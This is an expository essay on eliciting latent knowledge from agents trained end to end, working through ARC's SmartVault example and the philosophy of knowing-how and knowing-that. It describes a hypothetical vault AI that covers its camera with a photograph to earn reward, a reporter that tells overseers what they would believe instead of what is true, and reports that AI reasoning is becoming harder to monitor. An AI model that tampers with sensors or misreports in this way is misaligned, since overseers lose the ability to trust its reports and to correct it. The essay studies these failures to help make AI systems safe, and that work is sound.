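# What an AI agent knows about the consequences of its actions when it has no explicit predictor

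## Predictors, reporters and agents trained end to end

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and takes actions that change them. Some agents have a component that predicts what each possible action would lead to, and they choose an action by comparing the predictions. Others use a single neural network to turn observations into actions, with no separate part built for prediction or planning. Training adjusts the network over many trials so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This is called end-to-end training because a single signal shapes everything between the observation and the action.

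An agent trained end to end can reliably bring about a result, but it is harder to tell whether the agent knows its actions will have that result, since by design it has no forecast that anyone could read out. People who oversee an AI system would like to ask it what its actions will bring about and get an honest answer, especially when they cannot check the answer themselves. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to give such answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, posed the problem in December 2021 for a system with a forecasting component, and its researchers held that the problem carries over to agents without one. That is open to doubt, because if nothing like a forecast takes place inside an agent, there may be no definite answer to what it knows about consequences.

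### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduced the problem with a toy scenario. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI works them instead. The AI is built around a learned predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge whether samples of predicted footage look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then runs through many candidate sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well.

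Many of the sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The predicted footage looks fine either way, so the search does not rule out such a sequence, and will favour it wherever fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief. Extra cameras would make the deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on the owners always having more sensors than the AI could fool. They wanted to find out from the predictor itself whether the diamond was still there.

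Asking the predictor makes sense only if it has relevant information, and in this case it plausibly does. Suppose a sequence of actions ends with a screen sliding in front of the lens. To forecast the frames that follow, the predictor has to work out what the screen will show, whatever is happening in the room behind it. A predictor that missed the screen would wrongly forecast footage of a thief lifting the diamond. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of linked variables in which the probabilities of each depend on the values of others. One variable might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the probabilities it infers must reflect the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues grant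 that a real network would be far messier, and use the Bayes net as a simple case that any solution ought to handle.

The argument that the predictor knows the camera no longer shows the room is stronger than the argument that it knows where the diamond is. To predict the footage accurately, the predictor must track the tampering, but it doesn't obviously need to track the diamond once the screen is up, because the diamond's location no longer affects any frame. Knowledge of the tampering would be enough for the owners, since they could reject any plan that interferes with the camera.

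To get the knowledge out, Christiano and colleagues proposed adding a second output to the predictor, which they called the reporter. It shares the internal computation that the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and it answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Humans can train it on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can see everything that happens. The trouble is that at least two different reporters would pass this training:

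- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal variables and converts them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy scenarios, what a person would believe is also true, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favor the translator. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for a human to detect, in which case the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Most work on ELK concerns how to get the translator. ARC's announcement of the work described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

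### Taking the predictor away

That description assumes the AI has a model to map from. This assumption may not hold for the end-to-end SmartVault, which has the same building, camera and diamond but replaces the predictor and the search with one network that takes in footage and outputs commands to the actuators. After each trial, a human watches the recording and gives a reward of 1 if the diamond appears to stay in place throughout, and 0 otherwise.

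At the start of training, the network's commands are close to random. In most trials the thief gets away in full view of the camera and the reward is 0. In a few, the commands happen to cover the lens with a panel showing a photograph of the diamond on its pedestal. The recording looks right and the reward is 1, so the training procedure makes those commands a little more likely in similar situations. After many thousands of trials, the network quickly and reliably swings the panel into place whenever a stranger appears at the door, because covering the camera earned reward during training.

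The standard vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's main textbook, define as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. The mapping itself is the policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

π(a | h, g),

the probability of taking action a given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far and, where the agent receives one, a stated goal g. For the end-to-end vault, h is the footage up to now plus the commands already sent, and the goal never varies.

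One of the simplest training rules for a policy, an algorithm with the name REINFORCE, shows how little has to pass between the world and the network. After a trial with total reward G, the rule changes the network's parameters θ for each action taken in that trial:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | h)

Here α is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make the action more probable. A trial with a high reward therefore strengthens whatever the network did in it, and a trial with no reward leaves the network unchanged. The right-hand side contains the reward and the network's probability for its own action, but no forecast that training could correct by comparing it with what happened next. A predictor's training makes that comparison at every frame. In the end-to-end vault, covering the lens has consequences in the room, but the only information about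 them that reaches the network is one number, the reward.

The argument that the predictor must know about the tampering does not apply unchanged to an agent trained end to end. Training would penalise a forecast that ignored the screen because the forecast would be false, but a command to swing the panel is neither true nor false, so its training depends only on whether it earns reward.

A piece of probability theory makes the gap more exact. Zhu points out that a policy and a predictor are two conditional distributions that one can derive from a single joint distribution over actions and future observations. With o′ for what the agent observes next, and leaving out the goal,

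p(a, o′ | h) = π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a).

The first factor on the right is the policy and the second is the forecast. Mathematically, either can change while the other stays the same. The same policy, with identical weights, could run in a building where the panel carries no photograph and swinging it across the lens only turns the picture black. Training connects the two factors. The policy favours covering the lens because doing so was rewarded in the building where it learned.

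That connection may carry a lot of information. Zhu writes that an agent can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world, but that acting well often requires it to capture the relevant dynamics implicitly. Researchers have tested such ideas both with theorems and by looking inside trained networks. Zhu uses "world model" broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Questions about consequences call for a narrower sense, a model that approximates how the environment moves from one state to the next under each action. A network can represent the present state, including a stranger at the door, without representing what the stranger will do if the panel stays where it is.

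### How much prediction real agents contain

Textbooks divide reinforcement learning into two families. Model-based methods use an agent's samples of experience to build a model of transitions and rewards, which they then consult. Model-free methods use the samples "to find the policy without first building the model" (*Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, 2020). These terms refer to what engineers put into the agent, so calling a network model-free doesn't settle what training may produce inside it. Model-free agents also vary a good deal, and many contain limited predictors.

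Planners contain the most machinery for predicting consequences. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes between planners that learn their model from data and planners that are given a known model, as a board-game program might be given the rules. The original SmartVault is a planner with a learned model, and its forecasts are unusually easy to inspect because they are videos. Zhu describes other planners that forecast in a latent space, a compressed internal code with no images to view. In a halfway design, a learned model supplies simulated experience for training a policy, which then acts by itself. Once in use, such an agent may never use the predictor that shaped its behavior.

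Next come agents with a value function. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy:

v(s) = E[G | s]

A related quantity, q(s, a), gives the same expectation for taking action a first. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) explains that Q-learning estimates q and derives its behaviour from those estimates, whereas an actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, together with a value function, the critic. Both count as model-free, but a critic is still a predictor, since training pushes it towards accuracy about the future. It forecasts only expected reward, though, and in the vault reward depends on how the footage looks. An accurate critic therefore gives a value near 1 both to a state in which the diamond is safe and to a state in which a photograph covers the lens, the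 two cases the owners most want to tell apart. An earlier layer of the critic might distinguish them, but nothing in the critic's target requires it. The finished agent also doesn't need its critic, because an actor can run alone once training is over.

Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that a more interesting SmartVault might train a value function or a policy to help its search, and that in practice one would care about ELK for each of these learned models. They leave this out because they do not believe it changes the basic picture. That is reasonable enough for a policy that works alongside a predictor, since the owners can still question the predictor, but less clearly so when there is no predictor.

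A bare policy is in this position, and REINFORCE can train one without a value function or a transition model. The end-to-end SmartVault is such an agent. It is at the far end of the range, so it is the hardest test for the idea of eliciting knowledge.

Agents built on large language models do not fit neatly anywhere along this line. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it by reinforcement on the outcomes of tasks. The second stage can be model-free in the ordinary sense, with no separate component that forecasts the results of actions. But by then the network is already a predictor, though of text rather than camera footage. Zhu observes that the text is full of descriptions of actions and their results, so learning to predict it can indirectly train the network to forecast consequences. Such an agent can also write out a forecast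 when asked, which the vault's bare policy cannot do, but that forecast may or may not reflect how the agent chose its action.

Overseers have relied on the reasoning that these agents write down as they work, but pre-deployment tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this is becoming less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the same tests, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes.

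### The claim in footnote 65

Christiano and colleagues want a way to get an AI to report what it knows, however training has shaped its mind. They concentrate on a predictor because it is the cleanest and simplest case, but they say in footnote 65 that the problem statement carries over "almost verbatim to model-free RL agents". They say it also carries over to any other system that was trained by gradient descent and has acquired some "knowledge" (their quotation marks) that helps it do well in training.

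The claim holds up well as a point about wording. The formal problem statement begins with a network of any architecture and a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Its examples of a loss include modelling video and a stand-in loss for reinforcement learning. The task is to supply a modified network that can also answer a question in natural language after producing its usual outputs. The modified network must take about the same resources to train and run as the original, and must do about as well at the original job when it isn't asked a question. Each of these conditions still makes sense if the end-to-end vault replaces the predictor.

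The remaining condition is that the network must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. Christiano and colleagues do not define "knows" formally, but rely on informal criteria and on cases that nobody would dispute. The predictor provides such cases, because its accuracy about footage from a compromised camera is hard to explain unless it knows the camera is compromised. The vault with the photograph does not obviously provide one. If its reporter says that the camera still shows the room, the answer is false. To call it dishonest, however, someone would have to identify something in the network that knew it was false, and the training history guarantees only a disposition to swing the panel when a stranger comes in.

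The owners could avoid the difficulty by training a separate predictor of the vault's footage, eliciting what that predictor knows, and withholding reward from any policy that tampers with the camera. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that a reward signal built with the help of ELK could train a model-free agent directly. This might well protect the diamond, but it would reveal only the predictor's knowledge and leave the agent's as obscure as before.

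Footnote 65 can therefore be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that if a model-free agent knows something about the consequences of its actions, ELK aims to get an honest report of it. Few people would object to that. The stronger reading is that model-free agents do know such things, in the same sense that the predictor knows about the tampering, and that a reporter could be right or wrong about what they know. This stronger claim needs a separate argument, and the one Christiano and colleagues give depends on the accuracy of a forecast.

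## Knowing how and knowing that

The network that issues a command to swing the panel may know something even though the command is neither true nor false. Philosophers call knowledge that people exercise by doing things "knowing how", and contrast it with "knowing that", which is knowledge of a fact, such as that a bicycle's back tyre is flat. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle and be quite wrong about what keeps it upright. If the end-to-end SmartVault knows only how to earn its reward, asking it to report what it knows may be like asking a cyclist to explain how they balance. However, some philosophers hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, in which case the vault might know a fact that it could report.

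### Ryle's examples

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Ryle (1946) complained that philosophers either ignored knowing how or tried to reduce it to the discovery of facts. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

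Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, described the opposite case, in which a boy learns chess by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they accept or reject. He comes to play correctly without being able to state the rules. Much as in the vault example, he learns from how his attempts turn out.

Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, separates two claims in the view that philosophers took from Ryle. The first, anti-intellectualism, is that knowing how is not any kind of knowing that. The second is that knowing how is some kind of ability or complex disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that recent writers have misappropriated Ryle's work, so it is safer to treat these claims as a position in the current debate than as a summary of all his thought.

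### The regress argument

Ryle's target was what he called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, to act intelligently is to do two things, first considering a proposition about what to do and then carrying it out. He argued that this leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument from these premises:

- **Action premise:** whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
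- **Intellectualist premise:** knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
- **Contemplation premise:** to use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate it.

Suppose that doing something requires using knowledge of how to do it, that this knowledge consists in knowing a proposition, and that using it requires contemplating the proposition. A cook making an omelette would then have to contemplate a proposition about how to make one. But contemplating is also something she does, so she would have to contemplate a further proposition about how to contemplate the first. She would need to contemplate infinitely many propositions before she could start cooking. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the intellectualist premise that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a proposition.

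The contemplation premise is a better candidate. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. She uses her knowledge that this will open the door, but she does not formulate it to herself or aloud. The action premise also needs to be limited to intentional actions, since a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. With that limit, the regress stops wherever someone brings a fact to mind unintentionally, as a driver does when she sees a red light and brakes.

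Ryle's defenders can make his regress argument without assuming that using a fact requires contemplating it. The stupid chess player knows the maxims but cannot use them, which suggests that using a fact always takes further know-how, and that restarts the regress. Intellectualists answer that knowledge of a fact is not inert, and that using it may be more like a reflex than a separate action. They add that if every use of a known fact required more know-how, every use of know-how presumably would too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own. This reply seems right, but it doesn't explain why the chess player cannot use the maxims.

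The regress argument therefore refutes the literal form of the legend, in which an inner recital comes before every intelligent act. Some scholars think Ryle wanted to show no more than that. The argument implies that agents with no explicit predictor do not act unintelligently just because they lack a forecasting step, but it does not show that they have no information about consequences. Ginet's door-opener acts on such information without considering it, and ELK is meant to extract information of this kind.

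Ryle's lecture also rejects a version of intellectualism about consequences, on which knowing how is knowing that actions of a certain sort, in certain situations, tend to have certain results. The view draws on the fact that much intelligent behaviour consists in taking steps that are likely to lead to a desired result. A model-based agent learns something very like these generalisations in its forecast p(o′ | h, a). Ryle's first objection is that a man might accept any number of them, and even teach them well, and still drive badly, while a clever cook might never have considered one. His second is that people reach these generalisations by induction, which is itself a skill. If that skill consisted in knowing another generalisation, about which bodies of evidence lead to true conclusions, nobody could make a first induction.

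The point about induction has little force against a trained network, because the training rule does the generalising, which can begin before the network has any skill of its own. The cook is a harder case, because she shows that a skilled person need not have considered how actions lead to results. She may still have that information, though. Ryle called this reply a "shuffle". He thought that crediting skilled people with "implicit" knowledge of maxims they might not recognise explained nothing, since a fool could have the same knowledge and still perform like a fool. Later philosophers took implicit, or tacit, knowledge more seriously and tried to say what must be happening inside a system that has it.

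### Habits and intelligent capacities

Ryle argues that knowing how to do something takes more than doing it reliably. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without a fault, but nobody calls either intelligent for it. An intelligent agent meets standards and also applies them, noticing and correcting its lapses and building on its successes.

In *The Concept of Mind* Ryle connected this with a difference in how people learn. Drill produces habits by repetition until the response is automatic, as when a recruit learns to slope arms. Training also includes a good deal of repetition, but it develops the pupil's own judgment, as when the recruit goes on to learn marksmanship and map-reading. When someone acts from habit, each performance is a replica of the one before. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind, however, is "still learning",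 in Ryle's words, because she tests her footing and changes her step in the light of what has just happened.

He also distinguished dispositions by how varied their effects are. Glass shows its brittleness in one way, by breaking when struck, while a skill shows itself in indefinitely many ways. An observer cannot tell from a single shot whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck or by skill. A modest number of different performances is usually enough, including what he does when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and whether he can advise the man next to him.

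The vault can be tested similarly. Suppose training produces two networks with perfect records, and both swing the panel across the lens whenever a stranger comes in. Then the panel jams. One network is rigid and keeps sending commands to a motor that no longer moves, so its reward drops to 0. The other is flexible and turns a mirror so that the camera sees a replica of the diamond in the next room. Ryle would class the rigid network's response with the seal's tricks, but he would have some reason to say that the flexible network knows how to keep a diamond in the picture. Both networks might have come from the same training rule and the same rewards, so we can't tell whether a policy has know-how or only a fixed response just from the fact that it learned by reinforcement. Psychologists use experiments to study a related contrast in animals, between habits and actions guided by an expected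 outcome.

Ryle's marks of intelligence do not always occur together in a machine. Developers often fix a network's weights when training ends, so the flexible network may no longer learn from one night to the next, though it can still respond to what it has observed so far on a given night. That seems a poor reason to deny it know-how, since a marksman who has stopped improving can still shoot. The range of conditions in which it succeeds is a better guide, but this is a matter of degree. A network trained on ten kinds of jam might have a drilled response to each and fail on an eleventh. Even so, engineers can test what a network would do if conditions changed, which is the question Ryle raises with his marksman.

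Some philosophers have applied Ryle's account to reinforcement-learning systems. They argue that being intelligent is nothing more than having the right dispositions, and ask whether such systems can be responsible agents. Ryle reserved the word "intelligent" for those who are responsible for their performances. *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, which is about people rather than machines, describes everyday action in a way that would suit a bare policy fairly well. In that description, past experience shapes people so that the world they act in is "positively and negatively charged", and its values attract or repel their successive actions without their having to work out what they want each time. An agent like this could be drawn to the right action without any idea of what the action would lead to.

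### The intellectualist reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001, when most philosophers had long thought that Ryle had refuted it. Rusu (2025) writes in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that, on their view, a person x knows how to F if, for some contextually relevant way w, x knows that w is a way for x to F. The view does not require x to recite this before acting, so the regress argument does not apply to it.

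The case for intellectualism rests largely on grammar. Knowing where the piano is, or who can play it, means knowing a true answer to the corresponding question, and "knows how to play it" looks like the same construction. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, accordingly describes intellectualism as the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. One answer is enough, just as knowing one recipe is enough for knowing how to make pasta.

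Noë, in *Against intellectualism*, replied that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take the proposal seriously. Other critics note that French and Italian speakers can say someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and that Russian has a separate verb for knowing how, which never introduces a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists have answers to these linguistic points, but grammar can hardly settle what a neural network knows. The intellectualist analysis is worth testing on the vault because it might be the right account of skill, whether or not the argument from English succeeds.

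Stanley and Williamson's account has an obvious difficulty, which Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, calls the sufficiency problem. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows, of a certain way, that it is a way for him to swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim. Stanley and Williamson answered that the beginner grasps this way of swimming only by watching it, whereas a swimmer grasps it under what they called a practical mode of presentation, meaning that she thinks of it in the manner of someone who can act on it.

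Critics find this obscure or circular. John Koethe suspected that it presupposes the knowing how it was supposed to explain, and Glick argues that it does not solve the problem. Stanley later tried to do without it, proposing that the swimmer must know that this is a way she could swim given her present physical state, rather than after some lessons. But suppose Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims but stays as physically capable as before. She could watch a recording of herself from the day before and learn that this is how she can swim as she is now, yet she would still drown if she fell into a pool.

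Carlotta Pavese has made the most concrete attempt to say what practical grasp adds, and she models it on computer programs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a system can execute, along with ways of combining them that it can also execute. On this account, practical representation brings ability with it because someone who represents a task practically represents every part of it through instructions they can carry out. The beginner at the pool has a description of swimming, but it isn't broken down into movements he can already make.

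Pavese has extended the idea to the representations that control movement, which need not involve concepts. This extension responds to evidence from patients such as HM, who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery. He still got better over ten trials at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Opponents of intellectualism take this to show that skill can improve without new knowledge of facts. Intellectualists reply that HM had to be told the task at the start of each trial, so remembered skill alone did not get him to perform it.

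If Pavese is right, a bare policy might have practical knowledge. The smallest operations in the vault are commands to actuators, and a trained network combines them into a performance that works. But we cannot tell from the network's success whether it contains anything that counts as an instruction or only behaves as if it did, because that depends on its internal workings.

### Ability without knowledge, and lucky knowledge

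Ryle's followers also face the objection that being able to do something is not sufficient for knowing how to do it. In an example by Katherine Hawley, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping infuriates him. She annoys him every time she tries, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him, because she has no idea that the tapping is what bothers him. Carter and Czarnecki report in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis* that arguing from such cases has become a popular way to attack anti-intellectualism.

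The usual diagnosis is that Susie cannot annoy Joe intentionally, and many philosophers hold that doing something intentionally requires a true belief about the means. This counts against saying that the rigid network knows how to get its reward. The network gets its reward as reliably as Susie annoys Joe, but nothing in its training required it to register which part of its behaviour produces the reward. It might also flash the lights every time it swings the panel, only because the two happened together in early rewarded trials and the training rule strengthened both.

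Other cases seem to show knowledge without ability. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play, and a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that he cannot perform. Anti-intellectualists reply that the pianist keeps a general ability that her circumstances stop her from using, and that the instructor knows how one does the stunt but not how to do it himself. These replies are plausible, and many intellectualists now accept some link between knowing how and ability, so these cases matter less to the debate than Susie's.

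The two sides disagree more sharply about luck. A belief that is true by luck does not ordinarily count as knowledge, even if the believer has good reason for it, and Stanley and Williamson held that the same applies to know-how. Yuri Cath offered a counterexample. Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a manual whose disgruntled author filled it with false instructions, except that the page on light bulbs happens to be correct. Cath's intuition is that Charlie knows how to change a bulb, although his belief about how to do it is too lucky to be knowledge. Other philosophers do not share the intuition, and an experimental study in 2019 found mixed results. The vault first covered the lens by chance, but thousands of rewarded trials then preserved that response because it worked, so its later success in the same building is not luck.

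Robert Stalnaker's account of belief largely answers the objection that intellectualism cannot apply to a network because a network has no beliefs. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. A policy could meet that condition without storing any sentence. But we can say which beliefs an agent has only after specifying what it desires. If the vault wants reward, it behaves as though it believed, correctly, that covering the lens brings reward. If it wants the diamond kept safe, it behaves as though it believed, falsely, that covering the lens keeps the diamond safe.

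### A way to act and its other consequences

Suppose the intellectualists are right, and the vault knows, in a suitably practical way, that swinging the panel is a way to get the reward. Then it already knows one consequence of its action. Brogaard (2016), in *Knowledge-How and Perceptual Learning*, describes intellectualists as holding that know-how requires implicit or explicit beliefs about a procedure that can lead to a desired outcome. But this knowledge has to cover only the reward, and the owners want to know about other outcomes, such as what happens to the camera and the diamond.

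Suppose the network knows that swinging the panel is a way to get the reward, and the swing also has some other result. It does not follow logically that the network knows the swing has that other result. Similarly, if Susie discovered the truth about the tapping, she would know how to annoy Joe, but she might still not know that the tapping also wakes the baby next door. Philosophers arguing about knowing how have had little reason to dwell on this, since they ask whether someone can swim or play chess, not what else happens when they do.

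Some consequences may come in with the way itself, depending on how the agent grasps it. All of these describe the same movement of the panel:

- sending a certain sequence of commands to a certain motor
- covering the lens with a photograph
- making the owners believe that the diamond is in the room

A network would know about the tampering if it knew the way under the description about the lens, and an honest report would then give the owners what they need. But if it knew the way only as a sequence of motor commands, it would know nothing about cameras. The intellectualist formula is consistent with both. The reviewer of Stanley's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Stanley says surprisingly little about what ways are, which is a serious omission here. Pavese's account favours the motor commands, because it describes a task in terms of what the system can directly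 execute.

John Bengson and Marc Moffett, who hold a variant of intellectualism, think knowing how to do something takes more than mastering the movements. They imagine a swimmer from the tropics who has mastered the motions that would get a person out of an avalanche but has no conception of snow or avalanches. In their view, he does not know how to escape one. By the same standard, a network that had mastered the right movements but had no conception of a camera would not know how to fool one, however often it did so.

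Ryle's tests can narrow the possibilities. The flexible network found another way to keep a diamond in the picture when its panel jammed, which is some evidence that it keeps track of what the camera shows and not just of its own motors. This is not evidence that it keeps track of the real diamond, because both of its methods work equally well whether or not the thief takes the diamond. Ryle also set a standard for knowledge of facts. He held that a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a list, but cannot use it to work out any other distance, no longer really knows it. By that standard, if some pattern in the network distinguished a covered lens from a clear one but only triggered the next command, Ryle would probably not have said that the network knows the lens is covered.

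Even an agent that has knowledge may have difficulty reporting it. Ryle observed that advising people how to behave takes abilities that behaving well does not, including the ability to abstract and to express. Fielders who catch well may sincerely believe that they watch the ball all the way, when they actually make quick eye movements ahead of it. Stanley argues that knowing how can always be put into words, and gives the example of a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his technique and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer's report is true and honest, but a report like it would be of little use to the vault's owners. A network that answered this way would swing the panel and report that this is how it gets the reward, which the owners could already have learned from a log of its commands and the rewards they gave it.

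## When a system represents a consequence and when it only responds

The same log of commands and rewards could come from networks that differ a great deal inside. When a stranger appears, each of the following would swing the panel across the lens and keep a diamond in the picture:

- A network with an explicit forecast forms a state that means the camera will show the photograph, and it chooses the command because of that state. It can also use the state to compare other commands, and can correct it if the picture turns out differently.
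- A network with tacit information has no single state with that meaning. Instead, some part of its mechanism suits the way the camera works, and that part shapes many of its responses.
- A network with a closed state does contain something that carries information about the lens or the picture, but it feeds one response and nothing else can use it.
- A network with no representation contains nothing that stands for the picture. Its commands have the right effect because of the layout of the building.

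A reporter could in principle read an explicit forecast, and perhaps a closed state. Tacit information would be harder to put into words, and a network with no representation would contain nothing to report. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling these cases apart, mostly for people or much simpler machines.

### The queen that comes out early

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses an anecdote from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess programmer said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program had no explicit representation with the content "I should get my queen out early."

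Cummins set aside the possibility that the program follows a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, and so forms the goal of bringing out the queen whenever it applies the rule in the opening. That goal would be explicit, even though the programmer never wrote it down. Cummins was interested in systems that never form such a goal, and he described three ways they could still contain the information.

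Information could lie in the order in which a program does things. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, although its memory contains no record of this. Similarly, a chess program might consider moving its queen only after finding no good move for a lesser piece. If its standard for a good move suits the later stages of a game, when aggressive moves are easier to find, few opening moves will meet that standard and the program will turn to the queen too soon.

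The information could also lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins imagined directions to his house that read "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." They take a visitor to the right place without stating where it is, because the location depends on the streets as much as on the directions. Someone with these directions and a set to Paul's house could find out whether the two men lived together only by following both routes or tracing them on a map. Even so, a visitor who ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain that Cummins had given the wrong information. The chess program might be like this if its clumsy tactics for controlling the centre led good opponents to play in a way that forced the queen out.

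Finally, the program might contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins argued that even this would not be a belief. A system can execute an instruction without knowing a rule, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled. In his view, a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if it exists in the system while the system runs, can be used as a premise in reasoning, and can be corrected by evidence. He contrasted the instruction, which does not meet these conditions, with the program's record of where the pieces stand, which can.

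In another of Cummins's examples, most people who want to start an appliance believe that it won't start if it isn't plugged in, and they infer from this that they should check the plug. A repair program might have only the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". Cummins disagreed with the many artificial intelligence researchers who regarded the belief and the rule as the same knowledge in two forms. He thought they were different knowledge, because the belief is about what happens to an unplugged appliance, while the rule is about what to do. A system that reasons from the belief will be slower than one that follows the rule, and will make different mistakes.

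Reinforcement could leave the end-to-end vault like the repair program, disposed to swing the panel without representing that a covered lens keeps the picture looking right. Cummins's distinction is less clear in a neural network, though, because no one writes its instructions and its weights serve as both program and memory. The best candidates for representations are the patterns of activity that the weights produce from moment to moment, since these exist while the system runs and further processing can use them.

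### States with a single use

A pattern of activity might carry information that the system cannot use as a premise in reasoning. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called psychological states "subdoxastic" if they help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, experimenters showed each of a person's eyes a copy of the same random pattern of dots, with part of one copy shifted sideways. People saw some dots in front of the others but could not say why. Their visual systems had presumably measured the shift, but they had no belief about it. In another, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, but they generally could not point to any difference from the original.

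Stich proposed two tests to separate such states from beliefs. First, people can ordinarily become conscious of their beliefs and report them when asked. Second, a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones, a property he called inferential integration. Suppose a linguist believes that English has a certain grammatical rule, and that if it does, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker may have the same rule stored in whatever mechanism lets him understand English. But if he comes to believe that the rule would prove Chomsky wrong, he won't draw the conclusion, because his reasoning has no access to the stored rule.

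The two tests can give different answers. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can become conscious of a principle of syntax but cannot reason from it. Integration is the more practical test for a network, because there is no accepted way to check what, if anything, a network is conscious of. If a state in the vault registers that the lens is covered and only stops the panel's motor, it is a closed state. If it also affects whether the network turns the mirror and which lights it leaves on, it works more like a belief. The difference is a matter of degree, and Stich thought the same was true of representation itself. On his account, to say that a state represents a fact is to say that it resembles the belief in that fact, in its causes or its effects, and how much resemblance is enough depends on the purposes of whoever is asking.

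The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated the same difference in 1981 with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. The rat shows its "belief" that the food is poisonous only by not eating it. A person who believes this can also warn a friend or feed it to an enemy. Evans's test is whether a state can serve many different projects. A vault that passed this test could use the fact that the panel blocks the camera to cover the lens when that earns reward, and to keep the lens clear when the owners ask to see the room.

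### Tacit knowledge as causal structure

Evans still allowed that information without this flexibility could be real. He described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has twenty entries, one for each word, and a rule for combining them. Both theories fit a speaker who understands all hundred sentences, so her understanding alone cannot show which, if either, she tacitly knows.

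Evans looked for the difference in what causes a speaker to understand a sentence. She tacitly knows the theory with twenty entries if, for each name, a single state explains her understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. We can test this by watching how she gains and loses understanding. If she learns a new name from one sentence, she should at once understand it in the other nine. If an injury destroys her grasp of a name, she should lose all ten sentences together. A speaker with a hundred separate dispositions could lose them one by one. Martin Davies generalized this into a requirement that the causal structure of the speaker match the structure of derivations in the theory.

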